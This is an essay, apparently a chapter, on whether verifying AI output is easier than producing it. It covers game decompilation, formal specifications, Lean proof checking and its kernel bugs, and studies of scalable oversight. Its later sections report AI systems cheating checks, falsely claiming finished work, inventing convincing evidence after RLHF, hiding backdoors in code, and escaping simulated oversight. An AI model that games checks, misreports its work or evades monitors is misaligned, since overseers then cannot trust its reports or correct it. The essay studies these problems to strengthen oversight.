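Checking is much easier when the right answer already exists. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old video games, working from the finished program, so that they can modify the games or move them to new machines. This is called decompilation. In the strictest version, matching decompilation, TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the new code has to produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte, when built with the same compiler and settings. (A compiler translates source code into a program the computer can run.)

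A computer can make this comparison without human judgement. If every byte matches, the new program must behave exactly like the old one, so the check essentially never accepts a program that behaves differently. An AI agent can therefore keep trying for hours and find out after each attempt whether it has succeeded.

In late 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described a project to rebuild *Snowboard Kids 2*. The matched share of the game rose from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November, then reached 45% by 2 December, after the developer set Claude to work unsupervised. Claude took the simplest functions first, so the pace may not have lasted. TechSpot notes that AI has often completed projects that volunteers had already spent five or six years on.

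Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a project that began without an automatic check. He had AI agents rebuild a shooter that Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (2026) identifies as the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable.

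The code was also wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts as unnecessary. They had replaced simple settings with a lookup that ran orders of magnitude more slowly. The code would still have looked good in a quick test or a quick read, and the visible progress had convinced Heumann's team that its quality was high.

Heumann blames the lack of a definition of "correct". The team wanted a faithful copy but also wanted to modernise the game, so the reviewer couldn't tell which differences were mistakes. It often accepted a difference without checking the original, because the agent that wrote the code had left a comment justifying it. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had suggested asking for explanations to make checking easier, but in this case the explanations helped bad code pass review.

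The team then added a check that compared each function with the original. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October, after three months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions. The functions that don't match may still be right, because different bytes can do the same job, but this check can't show which ones are.

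A match also doesn't mean the code is readable, and it guarantees that any bugs in the original are still there. Heumann's team had hoped to fix bugs and security holes, but a corrected function would no longer match. They postponed the modernisation to concentrate on reproducing the original.

Even with such a good check available, the people running decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects, couldn't keep up. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site announced its closure in October 2026. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, and that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a version that worked at a basic level. People were taking others' unfinished projects, completing them with AI and rushing out versions that barely ran.

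Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects were mainly human work. Code that matches the original doesn't show who rebuilt it, which is the same problem as in detecting machine-written text. The site had displayed the percentage of matched code to keep volunteers motivated, but Encounter said this had become "a hollow numbers game".

### Can you say exactly what you want?

Most new software has no original to compare it with, so somebody has to write the specification. Wentworth thought this could cancel out the advantage of checking. He imagined outsourcing part of an app and getting back a large amount of code. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. But he argued that expressing what he wants in such a tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often doesn't understand what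 he wants well enough to do it.

The proof itself is becoming less of an obstacle. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) argues that AI is well suited to writing these proofs, because a program called a verifier rejects any that don't work. Nobody has to read the proof, so it doesn't matter if it is ugly. A person still has to read the specification, because the verifier can't check whether it describes what the customer wanted.

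Wentworth's objection fails for some programs. The specification for a program that sorts a list is that the output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. This is much shorter than most fast sorting programs, but it is still easy to get wrong. If you forget the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the verifier will accept a proof that it does.

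The objection is stronger for something like payroll software, where much of the program consists of rules about pay and tax. A complete specification would have to contain all the same rules, so it might be nearly as long as the program.

The SWE-bench audits also give Wentworth some support. Tests are a partial specification, and many of them required things that the task description didn't mention, even after three experts had screened every task. But developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, not to define what any acceptable fix must do, so people who set out to write a specification should do better.

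Customers might also specify only the requirements whose failure would be most serious, such as that a program must never open a file outside a certain folder. That requirement takes one sentence however long the program is, but it has to be formalized carefully. Someone who wrote "the path must start with /safedir" would be repeating ChatGPT's mistake, and a program with the same security hole could then be proved to meet the specification. A better version would refer to the file's actual location. It would also have to allow for links, which sit in one folder but open a file in another, so the proof would rest on assumptions about how the operating system handles them. Wentworth expected security experts to be very suspicious of assumptions like these.

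Reusing a specification also reduces the effort per version. Suppose a program takes ten hours to write by hand and ten hours to specify. Checking a single version against the specification saves nothing. But if AI agents produce a hundred versions over the program's lifetime and the requirements stay the same, the specification takes six minutes per version. A careful specification is therefore more worthwhile when code is easy to produce. Wentworth's comparison with writing the code once leaves this out.

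His point about not knowing what you want is harder to answer. Heumann's team could compare against the complete original game, but they still accepted bad code for a month because they hadn't decided which differences from the original they wanted, and a verifier couldn't have decided that for them.

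## Is checking a proof easier than finding one?

A mathematical proof can be extremely hard to find but very easy to check once someone has written it in a formal language. A formal proof spells out every step, so a program can test each one without understanding the subject. That makes mathematics the best case for Leike's principle. But people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted and what follows from it.

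### How a proof checker works

The best-known proof checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026). Its users have since built a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

Here is a complete Lean proof that if there is rain and wind, then there is wind and rain. It follows an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*.

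```
theorem swap (rain wind : Prop) : rain ∧ wind → wind ∧ rain := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. "Prop" means that rain and wind are claims that could be true or false, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". `intro h` assumes "rain and wind" and names this assumption h. `apply And.intro` then splits the remaining goal, "wind and rain", into two goals, first wind and then rain. The right half of h proves wind and the left half proves rain. If you swapped the last two lines, Lean would report an error, because it would get a proof of rain where it needed a proof of wind.

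Lean turns these instructions into a more basic object called a proof term, which in this case is `fun ⟨r, w⟩ => ⟨w, r⟩`. A proof of "rain and wind" is a pair containing a proof of each. The term is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel then checks that the result is a proof of wind followed by a proof of rain. The kernel checks longer proofs in the same mechanical way.

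Only the kernel has to be right. Lean can also prove this theorem with the single command `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. If a bug made `grind` produce an invalid proof, the kernel would reject it. The kernel also checks proofs by people and AI models, so the author's skill and honesty don't matter. De Moura gives the example of a problem that Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon solved, for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered a $1,000 prize. ChatGPT wrote the Lean proof, but nobody had to trust ChatGPT because the kernel checked the proof.

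### Search effort and checking effort

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the group had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

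In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of proof checkers, Lean's official kernel rechecks the finished Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and a related one about the Euler equations in 11.2 minutes of processor time. The fastest of the other checkers is 41 times quicker, taking about 16 seconds.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the search would have taken 880,000 agent-hours, or nearly five million times as long as the official kernel's check. This comparison is rough. Some agents probably worked for less time, but an agent also uses far more computing power than a proof checker.

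The comparison should also include the 17 hours, because the kernel can't check a paper written in English. Someone has to formalise it first, and until recently this was the main obstacle. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He assumes a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours of human work.

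Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude, but he compares hours of human work with the elapsed time of an AI system's run. One reader replied, without giving a source, that the formalisation had used $1 million to $2 million of computing, which would make it only about ten times cheaper than paying mathematicians. Even a tenfold saving is large, and the computing will presumably get cheaper.

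The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows how little anyone has to read to check a proof. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it came as Lean code with a four-page note but no paper. The code was 17 million lines long, so someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

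*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. A day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

Formal proofs of the same result can differ greatly in length. VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that AI systems proved in November, concerns two similar-looking formulas. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas get longer very quickly as the table grows, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's result, which is that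 computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

additions and multiplications, which is more than any fixed power of n. (The Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent.)

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines. OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). No mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof when the company released it. Aaronson nevertheless thinks the Lean versions make the proofs considerably more certain than journals normally require. Lean's kernel checks every step, whereas a referee reading 70 pages can get tired or skip one that looks routine.

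### Can the checker be wrong?

The kernel is still a program, so it can have bugs. Lean's developers fixed two serious ones in July 2026. Either could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which anyone can derive any theorem.

Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's release notes (2026) point out that such code already had more direct ways to cheat. The flaw didn't affect the recommended method for checking a proof from someone you don't trust, which uses a separate tool called comparator.

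The other bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered, was worse because it worked even with comparator. The kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, that got past both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, which a different programmer had written in a different language. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs.

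Neither bug is likely to let an honest mistake through. Ordinary Lean code couldn't reach the second one, because another part of Lean would have caught the faulty definition before it got to the kernel, so somebody had to build a proof specifically to exploit it. False acceptances by a proof checker are therefore extremely rare if authors make mistakes at random, but a determined attacker has produced them.

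Independent checkers make it harder to get an invalid proof accepted, since an attacker needs a flaw in each of them. The Arena lists more than 30, including ones written in COBOL and in TeX, a typesetting language. The official kernel rejects all 97 of the Arena's invalid test proofs, though some of the experimental checkers accept a few. The 97 proofs test for problems people have already thought of, so a perfect score doesn't show how often a checker would fail on new ones.

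Several checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, which contains no code that could interfere with the checkers.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't verify that the statement is the one people care about. Program specifications have the same problem, although famous theorems usually have much shorter specifications than payroll software.

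Mathlib states the Riemann Hypothesis in one line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is one half. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib similarly sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0. This is harmless if everyone remembers it, but a statement that omits such a case can turn out to be trivially true or false.

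The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for trusting the proof: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Software can verify the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had carefully vetted Mathlib's definition.

The third condition matters because 17 million lines of code leave plenty of room to redefine a term. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned that a language model may rewrite a problem as an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. He didn't describe a particular case in the message. For the Riemann proof, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched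 it.

Errors in formal statements are common when nobody has vetted them this carefully. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half of the 488 competition problems in miniF2F, a widely used problem set. Some formal versions were simpler than the originals, so a model could prove them without solving the problem the competition had set.

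Formal versions of famous problems can also contain mistakes. In January 2026, months before OpenAI's result, Lean users were discussing a bet that Lean could settle. The Zulip Chat Archive (2026) shows them considering whether an existing formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem could be trivially refuted because of a mistake in its wording, not because of anything about fluids. One participant remarked that the attempt was at least helping to build a list of things to avoid. The kernel could have accepted a refutation of that version, because the proof itself would have been valid.

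Even when a definition looks right, a small omission can change what the theorem means. In VP ≠ VNP, a calculation may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the formal definition left this out, the theorem would cover only a weaker type of calculation and would show much less about how hard the permanent is to compute. Catching the omission takes a reader who knows the subject, but that reader needs to read only the definitions, because most of the 73,000 lines in Anthropic's proof can't affect the theorem's meaning.

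### What follows from the theorem?

Someone who has checked both the proof and the statement may still misjudge what the theorem implies. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code that accompanies the proof, establishes two of the four statements the Clay Mathematics Institute listed for its prize. Both allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that water left alone will suddenly reach infinite speed, or that engineers should stop using the equations. OpenAI describes the result as a point where the equations break down as a model, since no real fluid can move infinitely fast.

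Experts may also learn less than they hoped about the question behind a theorem. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it only to 96%, even though he was practically certain that the theorem was true.

A proof's practical implications can be urgent as well as unclear. Some US standards for protecting data against quantum computers rely on the difficulty of solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If an AI system found a faster algorithm for certain lattice problems and Lean checked the proof, people would still need to find out quickly whether those standards were safe.

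Lean could check a proof about how an algorithm's running time grows, but that wouldn't by itself show how long an attack would take on keys of the size people use, or whether a particular cryptographic standard depends on the problems the algorithm solves. Cryptographers would have to work this out, and they could be wrong even if the proof was correct.

A checked proof doesn't necessarily explain anything, either. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Alpöge's proof did establish something new, but the Lean and Mathlib communities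 were still looking forward to mathematicians explaining its ideas.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs are still arguments written for people to read. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use it in other work, and they are likely to find any error as they do so.

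De Millo and his co-authors used this as an argument against formally verifying programs. They expected such proofs to be too long and dull for anyone to read or discuss, which would leave nobody with good reason to believe them. They were right that nobody would read the proofs. But dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and others compared its statement with Mathlib's or ran checkers they had written themselves. Mathematicians still came to trust the proof through a social process, but they mostly examined the statement and the checkers, and hardly looked at the argument.

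Referees can struggle to check a long proof. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly spheres can be packed, in 1998. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade on a formal proof, which they finished in 2014 using proof-checking software.

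Experts miss errors in shorter texts too. In a post that skybrian quotes, Buzzard says he had two AI models write an exposition of some theory he needed for his work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and read it without noticing that one of its claims was false. A company's AI tool for formalising mathematics found an explicit counterexample, which let him quickly see that the text was wrong.

Language models were poor graders of written proofs in early 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people mark models' answers to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had two models mark the same answers. The two models gave credit for wrong or unjustified steps, and their totals were up to 20 times the human ones.

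Later that year, the gap between models and people was much smaller. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs that people had graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 85% accurate at judging whether a proof was correct, compared with about 90% for people. These figures combine wrongly accepted proofs with wrongly rejected ones. If half of the proofs were wrong, an 85% accurate grader could have accepted up to 30% of the wrong ones, and a 90% accurate grader up to 20%. Today's models are probably better, but even a 1% error rate would be far higher than any known for honest Lean proofs.

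Some developers use such graders to train models to write proofs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It first trained a verifier, using proofs scored by human experts, to list the problems in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but listing problems that weren't there. So the researchers trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real, and made its judgements part of the verifier's reward. They then trained the proof-writing model to get high scores from the verifier and to assess its own work honestly.

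Checking the verifier's reasons raised the quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, as measured by the model that did the checking, but didn't make its scores more accurate. The better justifications still help a person who has to read them. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, so an imperfect grader can help train a very strong prover.

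In mathematics, developers can increasingly do without graders like these by having a model write the proof in Lean. That isn't an option for arguments whose terms nobody can define precisely. An argument that an AI system is safe to deploy, for example, may depend on what counts as deception or how people will use the system. Much of the alignment research that Leike hoped to hand over to AI is of this kind, so reviewers will have to read and judge it much as they do now.

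## Does checking stay easier when the producer is stronger or trained to satisfy the checker?

A reviewer who can judge this year's models may do worse on next year's, because developers may have made the new models more capable or trained them to win the reviewer's approval. Researchers have found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, and that training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Better checkers make up for some of this, but how much varies a lot between tasks.

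### Stronger producers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI compared how fast models improve at writing and at finding flaws in what they write. They trained five language models of different ability both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The share of summaries in which human readers found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Even among summaries in which readers did find a flaw, models had more trouble pointing out flaws in those written by stronger models.

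But when each model criticised its own summaries, the stronger models made helpful criticisms more often, so their ability to find flaws had improved faster than the flaws had become harder to find. The experiments on text detection showed the same pattern in 2026. The 2022 result was less clear on four artificial tasks, including addition and 3-SAT, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

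In that comparison, the critic improved along with the writer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured what happens when the checker stays the same while the writer changes. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged solutions by all 15 without seeing the correct answers. To compare mistakes fairly, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

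In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every judge showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to detect. A strong model that overlooked a case early on tended to reason consistently from there to a well-organised wrong answer.

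Even so, a solution that passes the judge can deserve more trust when it comes from the strong model. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. The judge passes 90% of right solutions from either model, 32% of the weak model's wrong ones and 83% of the strong model's wrong ones. About 65% of the weak model's passing solutions would then be right, compared with about 91% of the strong model's.

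| | Right solutions passed | Wrong solutions passed | Share of passed solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 36 of 40 | 19 of 60 | 35% |
| Strong model | 81 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 9% |

The strong model's accepted work is much more reliable than the weak model's, but the judge adds almost nothing to its reliability. Judging reduces the error rate among accepted work from 60% to 35% for the weak model, but only from 10% to 9% for the strong one. This judge would be little help to an overseer who needs to catch the strong model's few remaining errors.

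Zhou and colleagues found cases of this. On mathematics problems that most of the models could solve, they used GPT-4o to filter out bad solutions by two models from the same family. The weaker model improved more, which narrowed the gap between them from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, but on hard mathematics problems the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference when the solutions came from a strong model. These models are well behind today's, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the reason strong models' mistakes are hard to spot may well still apply.

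Shared blind spots could also explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%, since the judge and the stronger model both come from the Qwen family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests a closely related possibility with six models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for some judges being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. This is a good reason to have a different model do the checking.

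### Producers that try to get past the checker

The mistakes in those experiments were unintentional. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates each player from the results of games. A player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11.

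Each model had a general rating, taken from a public website where people compare chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. The researchers fitted lines relating the general ratings to the game ratings, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general rating started 400 points below that of the system it oversaw.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
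|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden malfunction | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it may look, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates also take into account Leike's proposed remedy, in which each trusted model helps oversee a slightly stronger one. Intermediate steps make each contest more even, but every step has to succeed. For example, if each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work only about 51% of the time.

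These numbers are extrapolations, and the one for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the games the models played. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger models did better as attackers mainly because more of their hidden malfunctions worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working malfunction from a stronger model than one from a weaker model.

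In the other three games, general ability improved the overseer's play more than the opponent's. Overseers should therefore win these games more often if both sides improve together, though an opponent with much more general ability than its overseer would still be dangerous. How far this applies outside the games is uncertain, because Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to do it, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

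Giving the checker a narrower job may help. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that model judges got worse at detecting deception as the deceiving models got larger, because the larger models produced more convincing fake files and made-up reasoning. In the paper's alternative, the judge extracts only simple facts, and a conventional program works out what follows from them. This helped most with the largest models, and even a small judge did well. The judge must still get the facts right, and someone must have written down what to check.

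### Picking the best of many attempts

Checkers can also let through more errors without getting worse, if people use them to pick from many attempts. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and only 1 in 100 of a model's answers to a problem is right. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker passes all 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of what passes is wrong.

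On a harder problem, only 1 answer in 1,000 is right. For every 10 right answers the same checker passes, it now also passes about 100 wrong ones, so about 91% of the answers that pass are wrong. Trying again until an answer passes doesn't change that percentage.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula. If a fraction $\alpha$ of answers is right, the checker wrongly accepts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the wrong ones, and a fraction $\rho$ of all answers passes, then the share of passing answers that are wrong is

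$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho}.$$

The overseer usually doesn't know $\alpha$ but can observe $\rho$, so the formula is useful as a warning. In the harder example, 1.1% of answers pass, barely more than the checker's false acceptance rate of 1%. When the two rates are that close, nearly everything that passes is wrong.

In the paper, people also rechecked real answers that had passed. The more attempts a model had needed before an answer passed, the more often that answer was false. AI judges that did the same rechecking underestimated the problem.

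Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in code. They used two collections of short programming tasks, accepted any program that passed the original tests, and ran many more tests to check whether it was correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

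Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. Several weak models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. This is compatible with Zhou's finding that strong models' errors are harder to catch, because Zhou's team measured the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl's team measured the share of passing answers that are wrong. In the example with 100 problems, the strong model does worse on the first measure (83% against 32%) and better on the second (9% against 35%).

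More attempts can even do harm if wrong answers are penalised. Stroebl and colleagues gave a model one point for each correct program, deducted points for each faulty one that passed, and gave zero if none passed. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they analysed, even if computing were free. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. The effect was much weaker for some families of models than others, so no single limit is best for all models.

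*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives, and extends it to a third collection of programming problems. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that more attempts make it more likely that at least one is right. Without a reliable checker, though, a system that has to choose one answer, for example by taking the most common, soon stops improving.

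For very hard problems, the checker must almost never accept a wrong answer. If 1 answer in a million is right and the overseer wants 99% of passing answers to be right, the checker can accept only about 1 wrong answer in 100 million. No human reviewer is nearly that accurate, but a proof checker plausibly can be for honest attempts, which is why it makes sense to let thousands of agents search for a proof.

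Adding a second checker helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example where 91% of passing answers were wrong, an independent second checker that also accepted 1% of wrong answers would reduce this to about 9%. But if it accepted half of the wrong answers that the first had accepted, 83% of the answers that passed both would still be wrong.

### Training on approval

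Unlike picking from many attempts, training changes the model so that it produces more of whatever passed. Leike worried in 2023 that training on human feedback would teach models to avoid only the mistakes people find, and a 2024 study supports that concern.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

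The researchers tried two rewards for the question-answering model. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. They had noticed that people checking programs mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
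|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of a program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People also approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work overall, although hardly any more of it was correct. The table covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase it shows didn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

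After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote more tangled code, which people found hard to follow, so they relied on their tests. Its wrong programs had typically failed a reviewer's first test before training, but afterward some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests, which the model had never seen. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

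Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded them for being correct instead of for winning human approval, their work became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. This is mildly encouraging for tasks where developers can provide an accurate reward, but it doesn't help where human approval is the only measure available.

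The models were small even for 2024, and reviewers with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But much newer models still misrepresent their work in some situations. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites AI developers' tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of cases. These rates should be much higher than in everyday use, because the tasks left no honest way to succeed. The rates also don't measure how often a person would have been fooled.

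A model that learns to pass one checker won't necessarily pass another. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) reports that a model trained against one text detector passed it 98.5% of the time, but the team's entries ranked only sixth and seventh against detectors the model hadn't trained on. Developers can therefore get a more informative final test by keeping a few checkers out of training. This works less well if all the checkers share a weakness. In Wen's experiment, the reviewers' tests were new to the model, but they were simple, like the ones it had trained on, and wrong programs still passed them.

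### Looking inside the model

An honest answer and a deceptive one can look the same, but the model's internal activity may differ. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method that uses this difference. A simple classifier reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and flags answers that are probably deceptive. A trusted but expensive reviewer judges the flagged answers, and a cheaper, more easily fooled reviewer judges the rest. The model then trains on both reviewers' preferences.

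Larger models' activations separate honest from deceptive answers more cleanly, but larger models might also be better at exploiting the cheap reviewer's mistakes. The researchers, who work at FAR.AI, found that the first effect was stronger. At the detector's most sensitive setting, undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed the same trend.

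Even 14% is a lot, because at this setting the detector had caught 99% of the deceptive answers in the data used for training. A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much deception will get past it afterwards. Presumably training favoured the kinds of deception that the detector missed.

The stated drawback is false positives. When the researchers trained the detector on the same kind of data they used to train the model, and set it to catch 90% of deceptive answers, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a large Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other collections of honest and deceptive statements wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. For Qwen, the expensive reviewer would then have to read at least 4,300 of every 10,000 honest answers, instead of 190. Text detectors also produce more false positives on unfamiliar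 kinds of human writing.

The test data were also rather artificial. Every lie was recognisable from the conversation, so a program that read the text would have done better than one that read activations. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on lies that can't be recognised from the text, where overseers would need it most. Hollinsworth and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models.

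### Research that no test settles

All of these experiments had an answer key, but much of the research Leike hoped to give to AI systems doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that without an answer key, people could deploy a dangerous system while believing it is safe, even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the research.

AI agents might help estimate the probability that the next, more capable system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, because they can't put the system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They then have to judge how much this evidence shows about the real system. One argument is that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and that agents trained on human feedback will learn to repeat them.

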